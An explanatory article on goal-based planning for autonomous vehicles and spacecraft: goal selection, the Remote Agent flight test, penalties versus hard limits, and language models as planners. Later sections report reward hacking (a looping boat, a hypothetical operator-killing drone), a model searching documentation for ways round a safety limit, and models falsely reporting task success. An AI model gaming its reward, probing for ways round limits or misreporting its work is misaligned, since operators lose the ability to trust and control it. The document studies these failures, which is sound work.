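A planner can find the tasks by working backwards from the goal. For example, if the vehicle has to find out whether oil is leaking at a certain spot, the planner searches its model for a task with that effect and finds "take a chemical reading". The preconditions of this task are that the vehicle is at the spot and the sensor is on, so the planner adds "travel to the spot" and "switch on the sensor". It continues until every remaining precondition is already true. The planner builds the sequence itself from tasks that engineers wrote.

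Working backwards can lead to many dead ends, so designers often supply recipes as well. Russino, Wang and colleagues, in *Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander*, use recipes for a proposed lander that would look for signs of life in the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. Each recipe splits a large task into smaller ones, until the planner reaches commands the lander can carry out. This is called a hierarchical task network. For example, studying a sample is split into digging, collecting, analysing and sending the results to Earth. The lander can choose from nine spots and send either raw or compressed data, so these two choices alone give 9 × 2 = 18 versions of the task.

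The recipes also contain human judgement. A sample has almost no value until the results reach Earth, so the planner schedules sampling, analysis and transmission as one block. This keeps digging from draining the battery before the lander can transmit. Russino and colleagues accept that the rule isn't always best. If digging took little energy and transmission took a lot, the lander might do better to study several samples and send only the most interesting results. They kept the rule because they expect digging and sampling to use most of the energy.

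### Choosing among goals

The vehicle usually has more goals than it can afford. Let goal $i$ have value $v_i$ and use $c_{ir}$ units of resource $r$, and let $b_r$ be the amount of that resource available. Set $x_i$ to 1 if the vehicle pursues the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The selection problem is then:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_{ir} x_i \le b_r \text{ for every resource } r$$

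In the survey, the current at site A leaves the vehicle 25 units for the remaining sites. It must maximise $8x_B + 6x_C + 5x_D$ while keeping $20x_B + 20x_C + 5x_D$ at or below 25. The best choice is B and D, for 13 points, the same as under adaptive planning. The mathematics is the same whether people or the vehicle supplied the goals.

The program in *Providing Goal-Based Autonomy for Commanding a Spacecraft* solves a version of this problem in which timing matters. In an early version, each requested observation had a fixed start time and duration, and only a limited number could use the same resource at once. Suppose a data recorder can serve two instruments, and scientists request observations at 10:00–10:20, 10:10–10:30 and 10:15–10:40. All three overlap from 10:15 to 10:20, so the program has to reject one. Fixed times simplify the search because the program only has to accept or reject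 each request, but it can't keep all three observations by starting the last one at 10:20.

A goal's value is harder to quantify than its energy use. Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues illustrate this in *Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions* with two hypothetical plans for the Europa lander. One plan returns a single sample with signs of life and little else. The other returns two samples without signs of life, along with seismic data and a panorama. If designers add up points for everything, the two plans could get the same score, although scientists would hardly consider them equal. The researchers' prototype software for the lander avoids this by keeping completed objectives and expected scientific return separate in a hierarchy. Designers then don't need one set of weights that works for every combination, but they still have to decide which objectives take priority.

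### A site that nobody listed

Suppose the survey's operators ask the vehicle to find leaks and suggest starting at sites A to D. At site A, the vehicle has again used 45 units because of the current, and its chemical sensor detects a trace of oil that seems to come from another place, site E. Visiting site E would take all 25 remaining units and earn 20 points if the leak is real, or nothing if it isn't.

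| Choice after site A | Total if the leak is real | Total if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| B and D | 23 | 23 |
| E | 30 | 10 |

If $p$ is the probability that the leak is real, choosing E earns $10 + 20p$ points on average. This is more than 23 only if $p$ is above 0.65.

On a calm day, the vehicle would leave site A with 40 units left for the survey instead of 25. It could then visit E and D for an average of $5 + 20p$ points, or B and C for 14. Site E would be worth visiting if $p$ were above 0.45, because the vehicle would give up only 9 points for it instead of 13. The same sensor reading can therefore justify the detour on one day but not on another.

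The vehicle also has to estimate $p$. Suppose that 20 out of 100 places like E have a leak. The sensor gives this kind of reading at 18 of the 20 places with a leak (90%) and at 8 of the 80 without one (10%). The probability of a leak is then 18/26, or 69%, and the vehicle should go to E. If the false-alarm rate is 15% instead of 10%, there are 12 false readings, the probability falls to 18/30, or 60%, and the vehicle should choose B and D. The right decision depends on the false-alarm rate, which engineers may have had to guess for an unfamiliar stretch of seabed.

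Even at 69%, site E is a doubtful choice. It earns 23.8 points on average, less than one point more than B and D, and there is a 31% chance that the vehicle returns with only 10. McGhan, Murray and colleagues propose in *A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations* that operators set a limit on risk and the vehicle look for the most valuable plan within it. If the survey's operators accept at most a 20% chance of finishing with fewer than 20 points, the vehicle can choose E only if $p$ is at least 0.8.

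Their design also divides the permitted risk among goals, much as a planner divides energy. If a rover has two equally dangerous targets and the second has more scientific value, the rover should keep its distance from the first and use most of its permitted risk to get close to the second. McGhan and colleagues tried an early version on a simulated Mars rover.

### Forming and dropping goals

In choosing site E, the vehicle did more than replan. Replanning changes the tasks but keeps the goals, whereas the vehicle formed a new goal because of something it measured. This is the goal reasoning that Wilson and Aha study, and it usually involves four steps:

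1. The vehicle compares its readings with what it expected, and finds oil where it expected clean water.
2. It looks for an explanation, such as a leak nearby, a passing ship or a dirty sensor.
3. It forms a goal that suits the explanation. A leak calls for a visit to its source, but a dirty sensor calls for a sensor check.
4. It compares the new goal with its existing ones and decides whether to pursue it now, later or not at all.

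An error-handling rule, by contrast, maps the reading directly to a stored response. Goal reasoning can handle more situations, but a wrong explanation can lead the vehicle to pursue the wrong goal.

The Europa lander software does a limited form of this. In one of its reference missions, the lander collects up to three samples at a site, continuing as long as they show signs of life. After the first sample that doesn't, it drops its remaining goals at that site and starts digging at another. It also re-estimates the value of the other spots from earlier results and its own images.

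People wrote this policy, so they can work out its possible outcomes beforehand. If energy permits, the lander takes one, two or three samples at each site. Three sites give $3^3 = 27$ combinations, few enough for a reviewer to read. The vehicle still decides which combination occurs, because it analyses the samples itself.

The lander could not easily leave these decisions to Earth. Its battery would last about 30 days and couldn't recharge, and Earth would be out of contact for 42 of every 84 hours. Russino and colleagues estimate the total value of a mission that can replan onboard with this formula:

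$$U = d\,u_d + u_{\text{avg}}\left[b - n(P_G c_G + P_R c_R)\right]$$

Here $b$ is the energy available, $u_{\text{avg}}$ is the value earned per unit of energy, and $n$ is the number of tasks. $P_G$ is the probability that a task fails in a way that only people on Earth can fix, and $c_G$ is the energy lost while waiting for them. $P_R$ and $c_R$ are the same quantities for failures that need onboard replanning. The lander has $d$ chances to discover something better to do, and each adds $u_d$ on average.

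Suppose the lander has 100 units of energy for 20 tasks, which use 5 units and earn 5 points each. One task in ten fails. Waiting for Earth uses 10 units and replanning uses 1. Simple retries and delays fix half the failures at no cost, and replanning fixes four-fifths of the rest. The formula and its simpler versions then give these results:

| How the lander deals with failures | Points |
|---|---|
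| It stops for good at the first one | 45 |
| It waits for Earth every time | 80 |
| It tries again or delays the task, then waits for Earth if that doesn't work | 90 |
| It also replans onboard before waiting for Earth | 97.2 |
| It also finds two opportunities worth 5 points each | 107.2 |

(The 45 is a little high, because the formula for that case ignores the chance that the plan ends before anything fails. The exact average is about 40.)

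With these figures, most of the benefit of onboard decisions comes from handling failures, and only the last 10 points depend on discovering better goals. The formula also assumes that the opportunities are beneficial on average, but a vehicle that overestimates its chances at site E would lose points by going there.

Russino and colleagues report that retries and replanning each brought significant improvements in their simulations. Wagner and colleagues describe a field test in Alaska in which the software controlled a prototype lander that collected a sample, responded to unexpected events and sent its data to a ground station. The test is useful evidence that the parts work together, but it provides little evidence of how well the software would choose between sites on Europa.

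### The Remote Agent takes over Deep Space 1

The best-documented flight test of goal-based control took place in May 1999, when NASA put software called the Remote Agent in charge of Deep Space 1, a probe on its way to an asteroid. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that operators don't know the exact conditions on a spacecraft at each moment, so the operators told the Remote Agent which goals to achieve in a given period and let it work out the commands.

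The project began in 1995, when engineers at JPL challenged artificial intelligence researchers at JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center to build software in five months that could put a simulated probe into orbit round Saturn, even if any one part failed (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, 1998). The simulation was based on Cassini, a probe then in development. If Cassini's main engine failed, the probe would switch to a backup and restart a command sequence its designers had written specially for the manoeuvre (Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*). This solution suited only that manoeuvre on that spacecraft, because Cassini couldn't write a new sequence for itself.

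In October 1995, the researchers' prototype reached orbit in the simulation despite a wide variety of failures, some caused by unintended errors in the simulator. NASA then chose it for Deep Space 1.

The flight version had four parts:

- **The mission manager** held the long-term goals and gave the planner those for the next period.
- **The planner** decided which goals were achievable, broke them into activities and gave each activity a flexible start and finish time.
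- **The executive** turned the activities into commands and tried other methods when one failed.
- **Livingstone**, the diagnosis software, worked out what state the equipment was in and recommended repairs.

Livingstone used a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. After every command, it compared the craft's readings with the model's predictions. If they differed, it searched for the most likely explanation. Suppose the executive commands a thruster valve to open and the craft doesn't turn. The valve may be stuck, its electronics may have failed, or the sensor that measures the turn may be wrong. If another thruster with the same electronics works, a stuck valve becomes more likely, and Livingstone can recommend using different thrusters.

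Muscettola and colleagues argue that engineers can't write a response for every situation in advance, because several failures may occur during the same critical phase. A craft with 50 parts that can each fail in one way has 1,225 possible pairs of failures. Engineers can instead model the 50 parts, and the software works out the combinations when needed.

The team had planned a 12-hour trial without onboard planning, followed by a six-day test. In March 1999, Deep Space 1's managers asked the team to leave the camera on because they were concerned about its temperature. They also limited the use of the ion engine to about 12 hours, so the team shortened the six-day test to two days. Then an unrelated fault put the craft into a safe state on 6 May. Recovery took about a week, and the managers needed another week to prepare for the asteroid. With only one week left, they agreed to skip the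 12-hour trial and go straight to the two-day test.

The test began on the morning of 17 May. The planner soon began searching for a plan in a different order than it had in ground tests, although the conditions should have been practically identical. The team later found that the file of asteroid goals on the craft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan, which Nayak and colleagues present as evidence that it could handle last-minute changes. The mismatch was also a warning, because the people in charge had not known exactly which goals they had given the planner.

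The team then tested the software with simulated faults, which looked real to the Remote Agent. The camera's switch appeared to be stuck on, so the Remote Agent couldn't turn the camera off as planned and made a new plan that left it on. It then photographed asteroids for navigation, out of contact with Earth while the camera pointed at them, and started the ion engine.

### Two threads waiting for each other

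At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched the engine off as planned. The craft was healthy and the software was still running, but the plan had stopped advancing. The team used low-level commands to investigate and then ended the test. They estimated that the Remote Agent had met 70% of its objectives.

The cause was a timing bug in the executive, which ran several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. Two threads had to exchange signals. Such a bug can occur when one thread checks for a signal, finds none and prepares to wait. If the other thread sends its signal between the check and the wait, the first thread misses it and waits forever, while the other waits forever for a reply. Programmers call this a deadlock. They can prevent it by making the check and the wait a "critical section", which the other thread can't interrupt,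 but the executive's code lacked one.

The same two threads had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock, but this was limited evidence that they would not deadlock in flight. If a deadlock occurs on average once in 1,000 races, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 races on the ground, and about an 18% chance of at least one in 200 races in flight. The odds could also differ in flight, because a small change in timing can decide which thread wins.

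The deadlock was a failure of the executive, the software that carried out the plan. The planner had chosen suitable goals and a workable way to achieve them. An adaptive-planning vehicle with the same executive could have stopped in the same way.

The team found the bug by late afternoon and quickly wrote a correction. It also designed a new six-hour test for the remaining objectives and tried it on the ground overnight. Deep Space 1's managers approved the new test, which gave the planner new goals at two days' notice, but they refused to send the correction because nobody had tested the changed code enough. They considered another deadlock very unlikely in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case one happened.

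The six-hour test ran on Friday 21 May and included three simulated faults. This time, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so the Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence. Its record no longer matched the craft's real condition, but the difference was harmless. The Remote Agent completed the rest of the test, and the two runs together met all the objectives.

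That figure does not measure reliability. The objectives were abilities the Remote Agent had to demonstrate, such as planning onboard, rejecting low-priority goals that didn't fit and replanning after a failure. It did not have to repeat them for months. The team had also chosen the goals and the faults, and could shut the software down with one command. McGhan and colleagues call the test perhaps the most comprehensive demonstration of its kind, but note that conditions were very controlled.

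### Which systems choose their own goals?

The Remote Agent worked out many of its own activities, but people set its main goals. Curiosity's AEGIS software has more freedom in one narrow respect, because it picks scientifically interesting targets and observes them without waiting for people to choose. The team on Earth still uses the results to decide what the rover does next, according to Wagner and colleagues.

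NASA's Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy project has tested shared decision-making on Starling, a group of four small satellites launched in 2023. The satellites measured how the upper atmosphere affects navigation signals, exchanged their results and used them to choose which signals to observe next. They chose automatically, but people had defined the measurements and what made one more useful than another.

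NASA's CADRE mission will give three small lunar rovers a broader task. In *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*, Kanjumba (2026) describes it as a single request to work out together how to explore a patch of ground. The rovers will elect a leader, divide up the tasks and change the plan if one runs low on charge. They are expected to spend about two weeks mapping without anyone on Earth approving each turn.

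CADRE has not flown yet, so the evidence that its rovers can work as a team comes from tests on Earth. It will travel on IM-3, a lander built by Intuitive Machines. In September 2026, Kanjumba reported that the launch was planned for late 2026, but by mid-November NASA's schedule listed it for early 2027, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026).

| System | What people supply | What the system decides | Does it choose its own goals? |
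|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft goal-selection program | Requested observations | Which requests to accept | No, it selects from a list |
| Remote Agent | Goals for each period | Activities, timing and which goals to reject | No, but it works out many of its own tasks |
| Starling satellites | Possible measurements and how to value them | Which signals to observe | No, it selects among given measurements |
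| CADRE rovers | An area to explore | Who leads, and which rover does what | It is designed to create tasks within a given goal |
| Europa lander prototype | Scientific aims and a sampling policy | Where to dig, when to move on and what to send | Partly, within the policy |
| AEGIS | Criteria for interesting targets | Which target to observe | Yes, for single observations |

Of the systems that have flown, AEGIS's target selection is most like the survey vehicle's choice of site E, because nobody has to list the target beforehand. But a mistake by AEGIS does much less harm. If it picks an uninteresting rock, Curiosity wastes one observation, whereas a false reading at site A would make the survey lose both of its remaining sites.

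## What can go wrong when a vehicle pursues goals?

If a false reading sends the survey vehicle to site E, its goal of finding leaks is still sensible, but its information is wrong. Even when the sensors are accurate, the vehicle can fail because people stated the goal wrongly, or stated it correctly but left out a limit they took for granted.

Suppose the operators want to know where the leaks are, but they misstate the goal by awarding 2 points for every reading that contains oil rather than for every leak located. The vehicle finds one leak, takes 40 readings there and never looks anywhere else.

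A missing limit is harder to foresee. The leak at site E may be real and worth a visit, but reaching it may mean entering a busy shipping lane. The vehicle has no instruction to keep out of the lane because none of the sites on the original list was near it. A vehicle that picks its own sites needs written rules to avoid places that people choosing sites from a chart would avoid without them.

These failures need different remedies. A better sensor won't help a vehicle that earns points per reading, and a perfect scoring system won't keep it out of the shipping lane. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a collection of 26 cases where machine-learning systems found surprising solutions. In some cases researchers had to change a flawed reward, and in others they had to add a missing constraint. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the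 two fuzzy, because rewards and constraints define a task together.

### Putting a price on the reserve

The survey's 10-unit reserve is a hard constraint. Engineers could make it a penalty instead, by subtracting points for each unit of the reserve that the vehicle uses. Suppose they subtract 0.5 points per unit, and the leak at site E is certain. The vehicle leaves site A with 45 units, as before:

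| Plan after site A | Points from sites | Reserve used | Penalty | Score | Units left on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| E and D | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 5 |

The planner chooses E and D, and the vehicle returns with 5 units. The goal, the sensor and the planner's arithmetic were all correct, but the engineers meant "never return with less than 10", and what they wrote lets the vehicle use the reserve whenever doing so gains more than half a point per unit.

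A higher penalty for using the reserve would prevent this detour. Site D earns 1 point per unit of energy, so any penalty above 1 point per unit makes it not worth visiting. At 2 points per unit, E and D together score only 15. But if the vehicle then discovers a 5-unit site worth 12 points, it will still use the reserve. The penalty works like a hard limit only if it exceeds the best return per unit of energy any site could offer, and nobody knows that figure when the vehicle can find sites for itself.

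The shape of the penalty matters too. Some designers square the shortfall, so that small breaches cost little and large ones cost a lot. If each extra unit of surveying earns $v$ points and a shortfall of $s$ units costs $\rho s^2$, the vehicle maximises

$$vs - \rho s^2, \quad \text{which is greatest at} \quad s = \frac{v}{2\rho}.$$

With $v = 1$, the vehicle uses 1 unit of its reserve when $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.1 units when $\rho = 5$. The shortfall shrinks as the weight grows, but it never reaches zero. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training controllers under constraints, states more generally that a smooth penalty like this one typically matches a constraint exactly only as its weight approaches infinity.

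Very large weights can make a vehicle too cautious. If site D has a 5% chance of taking 5 units more than planned, all from the reserve, a penalty of 20 points per unit subtracts $0.05 \times 5 \times 20 = 5$ points on average, which is the whole value of the site.

A hard constraint supplies the missing limit, and engineers don't have to choose a penalty for using battery. The planner discards every plan that it predicts will end with less than 10 units, then compares the scores of the rest. But the constraint doesn't protect against a wrong prediction. If site E takes 30 units instead of the predicted 25, the vehicle will still break the limit unless the battery rule stops the survey first.

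### When breaking the limit would be right

Suppose returning with 5 units instead of 10 raises the chance of losing the vehicle from 1% to 5%, and the vehicle is worth 1,000 points to its operators. The extra risk loses the operators 40 points on average, or 8 per unit of reserve. Visiting site D gains only 5 points, so on average it leaves them 35 points worse off.

On one mission in a hundred, though, the same 5 units might let the vehicle find a second leak worth 50 points. Breaking the limit would then bring a net gain of 10 points. The hard constraint prevents this, which loses an average of 0.1 points per mission. The penalty of 0.5 allows it, but also loses 35 points every time a site like D is within reach. With these figures, the hard constraint loses far fewer points overall.

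A penalty of 8 points per unit would give the right answer both times. To set it, the engineers would need to know the vehicle's value and the chance of losing it, and both are guesses. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in machine learning, objects to trading off non-negotiable requirements. It accepts penalties for softer preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. Unlike a preference for sharper images, the energy reserve has a clear threshold.

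Limits can also be badly chosen, like the slope limit that kept Perseverance from driving autonomously for about two months. Operators can relax such a limit if they are in contact with the vehicle. If they won't be, they could write an exception in advance, such as letting the reserve fall to 5 units for a confirmed leak. But this exception would make a false detection more dangerous, because a faulty oil sensor could let the vehicle use its reserve when there is no leak.

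### When nobody writes the behaviour down

The survey's planner uses its scores during the mission. Engineers can change the penalty from 0.5 to 8, rerun the planner and see a different plan, but this doesn't work with a learned controller.

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts a neural network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Engineers then install the network on the vehicle, usually without the reward. The network converts sensor readings into commands using a large set of numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction such as "keep 10 units". Engineers therefore have to look for a misstated objective in the vehicle's behavior, and usually have to retrain the network to correct it.

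They often add limits to the training as penalties. *FAITH* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$r_\beta = r - \beta\,[h]_+$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $[h]_+$ is the amount by which the vehicle exceeds the limit (zero if it doesn't), and $\beta$ is the weight. With $\beta = 0.5$, this gives the survey's penalty again. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the weight is hard to tune. If it is too small, the controller may break the limit during training, and if it starts too large, the controller may learn too slowly.

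Other methods adjust the weight during training until the controller respects the limit on average. This is weak protection for a single mission, because a vehicle that returns with 20 units half the time and nothing the other half still has an average reserve of 10.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a hard override. The controllers had to keep a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simple drone stable with as few control updates as possible. In one version, a backup controller took over whenever the software predicted a breach of the safety limit, a method known as run-time assurance. The other version applied the same limit through an adjustable penalty during training. It had a violation rate of up to 35%, and its average time between updates was 21% to 52% shorter than with the backup controller.

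The hard limit therefore didn't reduce performance in these tests. But the tests suited it, because each system had a known balance point and engineers could calculate a backup that steered towards it. Similarly, a survey vehicle can go home when its battery is low. The safe action is less obvious for a vehicle that has misread its instructions.

### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a simulated vehicle that exploited its reward. The researchers trained a controller to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players are supposed to finish quickly but earn points for hitting targets along the route. They used those points as the training reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

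The trained boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting them each time. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players, without needing to finish the course.

Suppose a race takes two minutes and passes 40 targets, while the boat can circle the lagoon every six seconds and hit three targets each time. In two minutes it makes 20 circles and hits 60 targets. Circling is the best strategy for this reward, so a better learning method would only find it sooner. The survey vehicle that takes 40 readings at one leak has the same problem.

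The targets were a "shaping" reward, which is given for intermediate steps because the final result is too rare or too distant to learn from. DeepMind (2020) points out that such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". In a race, a potential-based reward could give the boat points for moving forward along the course and take away the same number for moving back, so a full circle would add nothing to its score. In the survey, the operators could reward only the first confirmed reading at each leak.

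OpenAI also suggested asking people to judge the behaviour. This can also fail, as Dharna and colleagues show with a simulated robot claw. People watched video clips and chose those in which the claw seemed closer to grasping an object. The claw ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

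### The drone that turned on its operator

The most famous story of a drone exploiting its reward never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated drone that favored destroying missile sites but needed a person's final approval. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After further training not to do that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

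The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton said he had misspoken. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) quotes the society's correction, which describes a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

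The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves. As a thought experiment, it shows a weakness of penalties, since penalizing one bad method leaves the others available. But it depends on an odd scoring system, in which the drone earns points for strikes that the operator has refused. If only approved strikes earned points, the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator. A hard constraint, such as a weapon that cannot fire without an approval code, would be safer still.

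### Language models as planners

Researchers have also tried giving goals in ordinary language to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which can write plans and issue commands. Engineers don't have to write step-by-step instructions for every task, but the model can misinterpret the goal or the vehicle's situation.

In an early test, Maranto (2024), in *LLMSat*, put a language model in charge of a simulated spacecraft orbiting Saturn's moon Enceladus. It had five attempts at each of three missions:

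- **Take a temperature reading below 100 km:** it succeeded four times.
- **Take two readings at different heights and tilt the orbit:** it succeeded twice.
- **Recognise that a mission was impossible and explain why, without using propellant:** it succeeded three times.

In its one failure on the first mission, the model had lowered the orbit's lowest point to 95 km, but the craft was still near the highest point, at 147 km. The model received both figures, inferred that it could take the reading, and took it at the wrong height. The sensors were accurate, and the error came from how the model interpreted their data.

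The impossible mission was to collect a sample from the surface. The software had no landing command and blocked any manoeuvre below 50 km. That limit held and prevented a dangerous action, although the model searched the documentation for ways round it. It didn't prevent pointless manoeuvres, however. In one run the model settled for an orbit with a lowest point of 51 km and used propellant to get there before determining that it couldn't land.

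Five attempts are too few to establish a success rate, and language models have improved since. A year later, the two best models in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) solved 63.4% of a set of robot-planning problems. Studies from 2026 mostly test models inside a larger system, which makes it easier to see where failures occur.

Even when people state a goal correctly, some models can still plan for a different one. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) includes a task in which satellites have to photograph places from two angles to make stereo images. One system, using Kimi K2.6, planned photographs that were valid individually but often didn't form usable pairs. Another, using Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes made up a plausible problem from the data files and optimised a "hallucinated objective".

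Models can also be wrong about whether they have finished a task. In the simulated robot trials of *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that failed any trials reported success in some of them, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so in all of its failed trials. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in every trial but took 30 to 150 seconds per request. A false report is particularly harmful when a vehicle is out of contact, because it would move on to the next task. The rover system in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) reports success only when it has evidence. In one simulated run, it completed the task but didn't report success because it couldn't get the evidence.

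### Valid plans and successful missions

Fixed software can check a model's plan before the vehicle acts on it. The drone system in *PEACE* (2026) rejects plans that have the wrong format or break a mission rule, and may then request a new one. The lunar rover's safety rules refused 3 of the 57 actions the model proposed in one run. The rover completed all 18 of its basic test runs without a hazardous action, and the rules, not the model, guaranteed that it would take no such action.

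Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a mission will succeed. In *GuideFetch* (2026), a language model wrote 180 plans for a simulated robot dog that guides a person and fetches objects. All 180 were valid and matched a plan that people had scripted, but the dog succeeded in only 72 of 90 cases when it did the two jobs in turn and 71 of 90 when it did them together. The scripted plans produced identical results, so the failures came from the plans themselves or from how they were carried out, not from the model's ability to reproduce them.

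*One Ocean, Many Tasks* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six small language models on underwater pollution cleanup, seabed scanning and pipeline inspection in simulated currents. The models succeeded in 31% to 55% of trials, while a set of fixed rules succeeded in 66%. The best model matched the rules on cleanup and scanning but completed only 27.5% of the pipeline inspections, compared with 60% for the rules. When a model's answer had the wrong format, fixed software assigned the tasks instead, so these scores don't measure the models alone.

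The models in that test were old and had only 6 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models. But a submersible may have to use a small model. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026) notes that running even a small model onboard can more than double the idle power use of an efficient underwater vehicle.

They tested four models on a fault that had occurred at sea, in which a weight inside the vehicle shifts forward and pulls the nose down. The tail fins can correct a shift of up to 24 mm at cruising speed and 40 mm during the faster descent. After a 5 mm shift, the vehicle should therefore continue. After a 50 mm shift, it should drop a weight and abort. The table shows how often each model made the right decision, with 30 trials in each cell:

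| Model | 5 mm, cruising | 5 mm, descending | 50 mm, cruising | 50 mm, descending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| gpt-oss | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% |
| Nemotron | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma 4 aborted every time, so it would get a perfect score on a test with only severe faults, but so would a single line of code that always aborts. GPT-5.5 had the best average, about 79%, but it didn't abort in two-thirds of the severe cases during descent. Descent partly hides the fault because the vehicle is supposed to point downwards and get deeper.

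A better diagnosis didn't reliably lead to a better decision. Nemotron included the true cause among its top three explanations in 60% to 78% of trials, far more often than gpt-oss, but gpt-oss made better decisions. Engineers who test only how well a model diagnoses faults could therefore choose the wrong model for deciding how to respond.

### Giving the model a smaller job

Several designs let the language model choose the steps and leave the numbers to other software. *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (2026) reports ten simulated trials of each mission and method. The underwater vehicle succeeded in every trial when an optimiser set how long each step should last, but never when all steps had the same duration. However, the optimiser can't repair a plan whose steps are wrong.

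A model can also be used only to translate, as in *OrbitTAMP* (2026), where it turns an operator's command into a specification that a conventional planner uses to plan one spacecraft's approach to another. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the results were close to those the planner achieved when given the correct specification. A fixed-rule parser met the specification 87% of the time on familiar kinds of command but 60% on commands with a new structure.

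*A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) recommends a similar role for LLMs at sea, with final decisions left to operators and validated planning tools. Engineers provided such a check on Perseverance's AI-planned drives by simulating and reviewing the routes before sending them. A submersible under the ice can still use a validated planner, but no operator can check whether the model translated the goal correctly.

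## How can each form be tested before use?

Nobody can correct a submersible's decisions while it is under the ice, so engineers have to find its mistakes before launch. This gets harder the more things the vehicle might do.

### Scripts: reading and simulating every path

A script without branches has only one path to review and simulate, but each independent two-way branch doubles the number of paths. Twenty such branches make $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ paths, which would take a single computer about two years to simulate at one minute each.

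Engineers can learn a lot from far fewer runs. Two runs, one with every condition true and one with every condition false, are enough to try every branch both ways. But many mistakes come from two branches that interact, such as one that switches off the sonar and a later one that needs it. Twenty branches form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, for 760 in total. Each run covers 190 of these, and eight well-chosen runs can cover them all. This method, called combinatorial testing, may still miss a mistake that occurs only when three particular outcomes combine.

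A simulation shows what the commands do if the simulator's assumptions are right. If the simulator is set so that site A takes 30 units, the survey vehicle returns with 10 units in every run. Starliner's sequence would also have looked fine in any simulation that started with the clock set correctly.

### Error handling: breaking things on purpose

Engineers test fault rules with fault injection, because simulating a normal mission doesn't trigger most of the rules. They freeze a sensor, add noise to its readings or cut the power to a unit, then check that the vehicle detects the failure and ends up in the intended state.

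In *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026), Bozzano, Fall and colleagues applied this to ROSACE, an open-source benchmark for flight control. They added a fault-handling component based on triple modular redundancy, in which three copies do the same job and the system uses the majority result. Their software injects faults such as sensor failures into the design, and generates and runs test cases to meet a coverage measure the user chooses.

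Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing during a flight. The vote fails if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or about once in 3,400 flights. This assumes that the copies fail independently. A test that breaks one copy at a time would confirm that the voting works, but it wouldn't reveal a software error that all three share, like the one in Ariane's two guidance units. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, notes that experience with digital control in the nuclear industry points to the same danger, and that the established defence is to give the copies different designs.

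The number of possible tests also grows quickly. If a craft has 50 parts that can each fail in one way, and engineers try each failure in ten phases of the mission, they need 500 runs. To try every pair of failures, with each one starting in any of the ten phases, they need 1,225 × 10 × 10 = 122,500 runs. At five minutes each, these runs take about 14 months. Engineers can therefore usually test every fault on their list individually, but only a selection of the pairs.

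The tests do not cover faults missing from the list or settings that people change after testing, such as the thruster values that operators uploaded to *Hitomi* in orbit.

### Adaptive planning: checking plans and counting failures

Engineers can't review an onboard planner's plans before launch, because the plans don't exist yet. They can write a checker that vets each plan during the mission, similar to those used for language models' plans. In the survey, the checker adds up the energy each plan would use. It accepts a plan to visit A, B and C, which would bring the vehicle back with 10 units of energy, and rejects one that adds D, which would leave only 5.

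Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A planner may have to search a huge number of combinations, while a checker only has to add up the figures for one plan. The checker is therefore simple enough for people to review very thoroughly. But if it uses the same wrong figure for site A as the planner, it will approve a plan that the current makes impossible. It also doesn't measure how good a plan is, so a plan to leave the ship and come straight back would pass every energy check despite earning no points.

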